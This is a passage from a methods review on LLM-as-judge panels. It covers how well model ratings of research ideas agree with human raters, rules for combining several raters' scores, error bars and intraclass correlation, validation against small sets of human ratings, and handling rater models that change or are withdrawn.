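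The ideas came from six systems, and the researchers didn't rewrite them in a common format, so Astra and the experts may have agreed partly because some systems produced more polished proposals than others. When the researchers expanded one system's short ideas into detailed plans without changing the core proposal, the average soundness score from Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the average importance score fell slightly. Soundness was the one property on which Astra agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

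This study and RQ-Bench tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Astra wrote all 72 ideas, so the experts' ratings show whether Astra can rank machine-written ideas. RQ-Bench shows whether judges favor machine-written questions over human-written ones. A judge that added a point to everything a machine wrote could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Model diffing is closer to the first test, so the preference found in RQ-Bench may bias scores less there. It could still bias them if one tool's hypotheses sound more like discoveries than another's.

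Other studies report that a model did about as well as a person, but the agreement between people used for comparison is sometimes very low. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read related papers and then rate the novelty of 98 research ideas, half by people and half by AI. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with the reviewers' average. On average, its scores differed from an individual reviewer's by 1.70 points out of 10, while two reviewers' scores differed by 1.73.

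Those reviewers agreed on whether an idea was novel at all only 57% of the time, not far above chance. A judge that gave every idea the same middling score might well have been closer to the reviewers than they were to one another, because it would add no variation of its own. Shen and colleagues also point out that comparing the model with an average of reviewers may slightly favor the model.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score images, job-application messages and humorous acronyms that people had made with a chatbot's help. GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores about as well as the raters' scores correlated with one another. This is encouraging because humor is as subjective as interestingness, but people rated only some of the submissions.

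The main result of that study was that people's expectations of a chatbot affected how they rated it. The researchers gave 162 people a description of their chatbot that overstated its ability, understated it, or was accurate. People who expected a strong chatbot rated it higher beforehand, and some of that difference remained after they had used it, although the description had no effect on the quality of their work. The scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues knew that a machine had written the hypotheses. The more highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even after the researchers adjusted for how the scientists had rated them. Anyone who collects human ratings to check a panel should hide from the raters where the items came from.

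### Is abstraction easier to check?

None of these studies had people rate how abstract a description is. Shen and colleagues came closest by testing Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings of scientific analogies, such as one comparing a drug implant with a leaking storage tank. The model rated how far apart the two fields were, how original the analogy was, and how deep it was, meaning how much insight came from matching the parts of the two problems.

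The researchers then took 20 pairs of analogies for each property, each with one analogy the model had scored high and one it had scored low. Two people judged each pair. The table shows how well the judges agreed and how often their choices matched the model's, leaving out ties.

| Property | Kappa between people | Choices that matched the model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between fields | 0.45 | 89% |
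| Originality | 0.33 | 76% |
| Depth | −0.13 | 60% |

People agreed moderately about distance, which they could judge by looking at the two fields. They agreed no better than chance about depth, even though the pairs contrasted high scores with low ones and the raters had definitions and examples. The sample is small, but it makes sense that the model matched people best on the property they agreed about most.

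Kempf and colleagues' abstraction rubric mixes both kinds of question. They advise asking what unit of text a reader would need to examine, which is like the question about distance because a reader can usually settle it by looking. The sub-score for conceptual depth is more like the question about depth, and people may disagree about it just as much.

For this reason, a panel would probably match human ratings better on abstraction than on interestingness, at least for hypotheses that stay at one level. This would help the paper's comparison of the two tools, because they differed more in abstraction than in interestingness. Agreement with people would probably be worse for the SAE tool's mixed hypotheses, where the rubric's two rules conflict.

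A researcher could start to test this without running any models. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much three people's ratings varied, and this separated task quality from the two subjective properties before any model had rated anything. With three raters, the measure is nearly equivalent to how well people agree. If three people rated 100 hypotheses for abstraction and their correlations were at or above the 0.47 that people reached on task quality, the rubric would look fairly checkable. Correlations nearer 0.36 would put it with the subjective properties. These figures come from only three properties, so they are a rough guide.

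The human raters would also need to rate some of the hypotheses without the rubric. Otherwise, their scores might match the models' scores only because both followed the same instructions, not because both would rate abstraction the same way without them.

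## Combining, reporting and checking the scores

Once every model has scored every item, the researcher has a table with one row per item and one column per model. The researcher then combines each row into a single score. The mean is the most familiar way to do this, but other rules can rank a different item first using the same scores.

### Five ways to combine three scores

In this made-up example, three raters score four findings from 1 to 5.

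| Finding | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean | Median | Standardized | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.67 | 3 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 | 4 | −0.20 | 3.6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 3 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.00 | 3 | 0.00 | 3.8 |

The mean puts A first because Rater 3 gave it a 5. The mean suits raters that are about equally accurate and use the scale similarly. It is also on the rubric's scale, so a 3.67 lies between "moderately interesting" and "very interesting".

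The median, or middle score, puts B first. It ignores how far an outlying score is from the others, which helps if a rater sometimes misreads an item completely. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses it for panels of three judges that check yes-or-no points. If two judges accept a point and one rejects it, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score no judge gave. On a scale from 1 to 5, an in-between value is often meaningful, and the median discards it. Here it leaves A, C and D tied. If the raters' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of three also has about 35% more error variance than the mean.

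A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With three or four raters it equals the median, so the two can differ only with five or more. Scores of 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean of 3.2, a median of 3 and a trimmed mean of 3.33.

Standardizing means subtracting each rater's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation before averaging across raters. C then ranks first because Rater 1 gives mostly 3s, so its 4 counts for more than Rater 3's 5. Standardizing is appropriate when some raters use more of the scale for reasons unrelated to accuracy. But four items are far too few to estimate a rater's habits, and C's lead over A is tiny. Each rater's standardized scores also always average zero, so they can't show that most findings were dull. A researcher who standardized each tool's hypotheses separately would erase any difference between the tools'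 averages, which the scores were meant to measure.

Weighting the raters by past accuracy ranks D first. Suppose Rater 2's errors on earlier human-rated items had a variance of 0.3, and the other two raters' errors each had a variance of 0.9. If the errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to these variances, which gives Rater 2 a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. The combined score then has an error variance of 0.18, compared with 0.23 for the plain mean and 0.30 for Rater 2 alone. The gain depends on having enough human ratings of similar items to tell which raters are accurate.

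Some evidence supports going beyond the plain mean. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025), several models scored one another's answers, mostly to factual and maths questions. Averaging the judges' scores worked better than relying on one judge, and weighting judges by a reliability estimated from the scores themselves helped further. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) let the weights vary from item to item and combined each judge's probabilities for every score. This method beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 test settings, by an average of 0.04 in Spearman correlation. The paper also found that the best rule depends on the task and the judges. A researcher with three raters and no human scores cannot tell which rule is best, which is a good reason to use the plain mean.

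### Modeling how raters depend on one another

More elaborate methods try to infer each rater's reliability from the scores alone. The classic one, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates how often each rater gives each label to items with a given true label. It starts by treating the majority vote as the true labels and estimates each rater's error rates against them. It then re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

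Dawid-Skene assumes that, for a given true label, raters make errors independently of one another. When several raters make the same mistake, it treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives their ratings more weight. In Kohli's test of nine judges, it lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would reach. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy added at most 0.2 percentage points on any dataset. Choosing weights from the measured error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

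The method also works poorly on short lists of 1–5 scores. It treats the scores as unordered labels, so mistaking a 4 for a 5 counts the same as mistaking a 1 for a 5. It also has to estimate 20 error rates per rater, or 60 for a panel of three, which is the same as the number of scores the panel gives to 20 hypotheses.

CARE drops the assumption of independence. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each score as a mixture of the item's true quality, a few hidden influences that sway many judges at once, such as length, and the judge's own error. For scores on a scale, the method works in three steps:

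1. It calculates how each pair of judges' scores move together once all the other judges' scores are taken into account.
2. It splits this pattern into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many of them.
3. It takes the strongest hidden factor to be quality and gives more weight to the judges that follow it most closely.

The split relies on direct links and hidden factors being few, and on the factors being unrelated. The third step relies on quality causing more of the shared variation than any bias does. Where that might fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking it against a small set of human ratings. Interestingness looks like such a case, since difficulty may well have been the strongest factor shared by reasoning models' ratings of maths problems.

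CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% relative to a majority vote, slightly more than the 25% reported for an earlier version. Compared with a plain average, it reduced error by 5% to 33% on six scoring datasets. The panels contained at least 11 small models. CARE needs many judges to separate quality from bias. Three judges are too few because they provide only three correlations, which are just enough to estimate how closely each judge follows one shared factor.

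In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove that no amount of scoring, even by a large panel, can distinguish quality from a shared bias if both influence the scores equally strongly. To get around this, they lengthen, shorten or reformat a text while trying to preserve its quality, and have the same judges score both versions. A consistent change in the scores points to a bias, and the method then reduces the influence of scores that change this way.

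On a set of restaurant and business reviews, the average error was 1.09 stars for the plain mean, 0.69 for CARE and 0.51 for VoirDire. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, CARE did slightly worse than the plain mean (0.998 against 0.981), while VoirDire did slightly better (0.951). However, VoirDire had an advantage over the plain mean because its settings were tuned on labeled examples. The basic idea can be applied without statistics, using only three raters and a few reworded hypotheses.

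### What an average hides

A finding scored 1, 3 and 5 has the same mean, 3, as a finding scored 3, 3 and 3. One rater rated the first finding trivial and another rated it extremely interesting, while all three rated the second moderately interesting.

If three raters all give a finding a 3, it can probably wait. If they give it 1, 3 and 5, the average is the same, but somebody should probably read the finding, because the rubric may be ambiguous, one rater may have misunderstood, or the finding may matter a great deal to some people and not at all to others.

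Disagreement among judges also helps identify verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. On MNLI, the majority verdict of Kohli's nine judges was right 90.9% of the time when all agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one dissented.

Publishing every rater's score for every item is the simplest remedy and requires no new scoring. It also lets readers recalculate the results with a different rule for combining them. Where space is short, a paper can instead give the range next to each mean, or the share of items on which two raters differ by two points or more.

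### Error bars over items and over raters

An error bar shows how much a result might change if the researcher repeated the study. The researcher could repeat it with new items and the same raters, or with the same items and new raters. The intervals reported by Kempf and colleagues and by Kohli cover only the variation from drawing new items.

The two tools differ by 0.47 points in mean interestingness on the Qwen pair. The three raters' separate gaps are unpublished, but if they were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 points, their standard deviation would be 0.40. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 0.23. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean for a large sample, but 4.3 for three raters, because three gaps give only a rough estimate of how much raters in general differ. The interval would therefore run from −0.54 to 1.47, which is consistent with a sizeable advantage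 for either tool.

A gap that was larger and more consistent across raters would pass this test. If the raters' abstraction gaps on the Gemma pair were 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7, the interval would run from 0.84 to 2.09, which excludes zero.

Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty. Their calculation assumes that the three models are a random sample of possible raters, but researchers usually pick the best-known models. The intervals also don't reflect any preference that all three models share, because a shared preference doesn't make their scores differ.

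A more modest check is to drop each rater in turn and see whether the conclusion changes. When Kohli did this, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 percentage points, and six of the nine possible removals helped. With three raters, a paper can report the results without each one in a single line, which would show whether one model was producing the whole gap.

### Agreeing on the score or on the order

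Suppose one rater gives three items 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. They disagree about every score and agree completely about the order. The intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement, has two forms that treat this case differently:

consistency = Var(items) / [Var(items) + Var(residual)]

absolute agreement = Var(items) / [Var(items) + Var(leniency) + Var(residual)].

Var(items) measures how much the items differ in the raters' shared view, Var(leniency) measures how much the raters' average scores differ, and the residual contains item-specific bias and noise. In the example, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.33.

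*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports both forms for a panel much like the one in the model-diffing study. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 each scored 900 machine-written research ideas from 1 to 10 on four properties. The overall quality score is the average of those four scores. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

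| Property | Absolute agreement | Consistency | Leniency variance ÷ item variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.21 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Feasibility | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.1 |
| Significance | 0.10 | 0.48 | 7.6 |
| Clarity | 0.22 | 0.61 | 2.9 |
| Overall quality | 0.20 | 0.55 | 3.3 |

The judges' average scores for significance, the closest of these properties to interestingness, varied over seven times as much as the ideas did, so a score depends much more on which judge gave it than on the idea. The judges still agreed moderately about which ideas were more significant. Most of the difference in level seems to come from Claude, since the other two judges agreed fairly well with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.40) and hardly at all with Claude (0.07 and 0.08).

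Consistency is the form to report for claims about a ranking, and absolute agreement is the form for claims about the level of the scores or comparisons between panels. Reporting only absolute agreement can make a useful ranking look worthless, while an arbitrary average can look reliable if only consistency is reported.

Judges usually agree more about group averages than about single items, because averaging partly cancels the errors on individual items. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two judges from different companies scored 2,070 records of AI agents at work. On one measure, their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 for individual records and 0.98 after averaging the records from each version of the agent. A panel may therefore compare two diffing tools by their average scores more reliably than it ranks two individual hypotheses.

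None of this shows that the judges are right. By the usual formula, the average of Wang and colleagues' three judges would have a consistency of about 0.79. But when three PhD students rated the overall quality of 20 of the ideas, the average of their ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.31 with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. With so few ideas, the true correlation could easily be zero.

### Checking against a few human ratings

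A small set of human ratings can show whether a panel of models is good enough to stand in for a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for single models that needs at least three people to rate the same 50 to 100 items. A panel's average score can take the place of the single model's score in this test.

The test sets aside one person at a time and checks whether the model's score or that person's score is closer to the remaining people's scores. Suppose three people give a finding 2, 3 and 4, and the panel's average is 2.67. When the person who gave a 4 is set aside, the panel is much closer to the remaining scores of 2 and 3 (a typical distance of 0.53 points, against 1.58 for the person). When the person who gave a 3 is set aside, that person is slightly closer to the remaining scores of 2 and 4 (1.00, against 1.05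 for the panel).

This gives the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. A model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

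Six models took the test on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Majority votes over several models and prompts did no better than single models that saw four human-labeled examples. A rater can also do well on the test by staying near the middle. On ratings of summaries, Mistral 7B was at least as close to the other raters as a person was more often than any other model, though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. GPT-4o did worse on this measure despite a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to very uneven human scores. Neither model passed, but a panel's average also tends toward the middle, so a correlation should be reported with any pass.

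A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the same people to rate every item. It replaces one randomly chosen human rating per item with the model's and checks how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.50 among people, it must exceed 0.45 by a statistically significant margin with the model included. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 with the best prompt for each.

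Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion to preserve. Agreement on interestingness could fall below 0.2. For instance, the English teachers who rated how enjoyable stories were had an alpha of 0.08.

Models do much better with a specific rubric. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 631 German student answers, and the models passed the original test on 90 of 103 grading criteria. But the researchers tried 523 combinations of prompt and rubric settings, and the best of so many is more likely to pass than one chosen in advance. The researchers still consider checks against human ratings necessary.

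Human ratings can also improve the scores. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) first use many autorater scores to learn a compact description of each chatbot and each prompt. They then hold those descriptions fixed and use a few human ratings to learn which parts people care about. Unlike rescaling, this method can change the ranking. With as little as 10% of the human ratings, it predicted people's preferences better than methods that used human ratings alone. It also gives confidence intervals, although the basic ones don't account for error in the first step.

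The method needs many chatbots to answer the same prompts, whereas a diffing hypothesis appears only once. A simpler version would fit

predicted human score = a + b₁ × rater 1 + b₂ × rater 2 + b₃ × rater 3

to perhaps 100 human-rated hypotheses, then test it on others. The fit would give little weight to a rater that people disagree with. It couldn't supply a quality that none of the three raters picks up.

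### When a rater changes or disappears

A panel of commercial models goes out of date quickly. The model-diffing panel of February 2026 used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Wang and colleagues, later that year, used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Companies also release new versions under nearly the same name. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by hand that the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables less often than the preview release (0.7% of responses versus 13.9%). A model's ratings could change just as much between releases.

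A newer judge isn't reliably more accurate than the one it replaces. Yang and colleagues compared MiniMax releases on four sets of judgments and found no significant change in accuracy from one release to the next. Two judges with similar accuracy can still give different scores, because they can be wrong about different items.

The safest way to replace a model on the panel is to have the old and new models score the same items while both are available. If the new model scores higher on average, the researcher can subtract a third of the difference from a three-model panel's average. A change in which items the model ranks highest is harder to correct, so the researcher should also compare the two models' rankings. After the old model becomes unavailable, both checks are possible only if someone saved its scores.

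Yang and colleagues recommend keeping raw outputs and recording how software handled unreadable ones. In one of their experiments, pairs of models debated which answer was better, and some final verdicts were far more accurate than the first-round ones. But the software had counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A, and nobody had saved the replies, so part of the improvement could have come from the software. A panel would have a similar problem if its software turned every unreadable reply into a 3.

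The record of an averaged score should include each model's exact version, the full prompt with its calibration examples, the settings, the date and every individual score. Researchers can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights and run the same rater years later. Including one such model in the panel would let researchers compare later panels against the same rater, even after companies withdraw the other two models.
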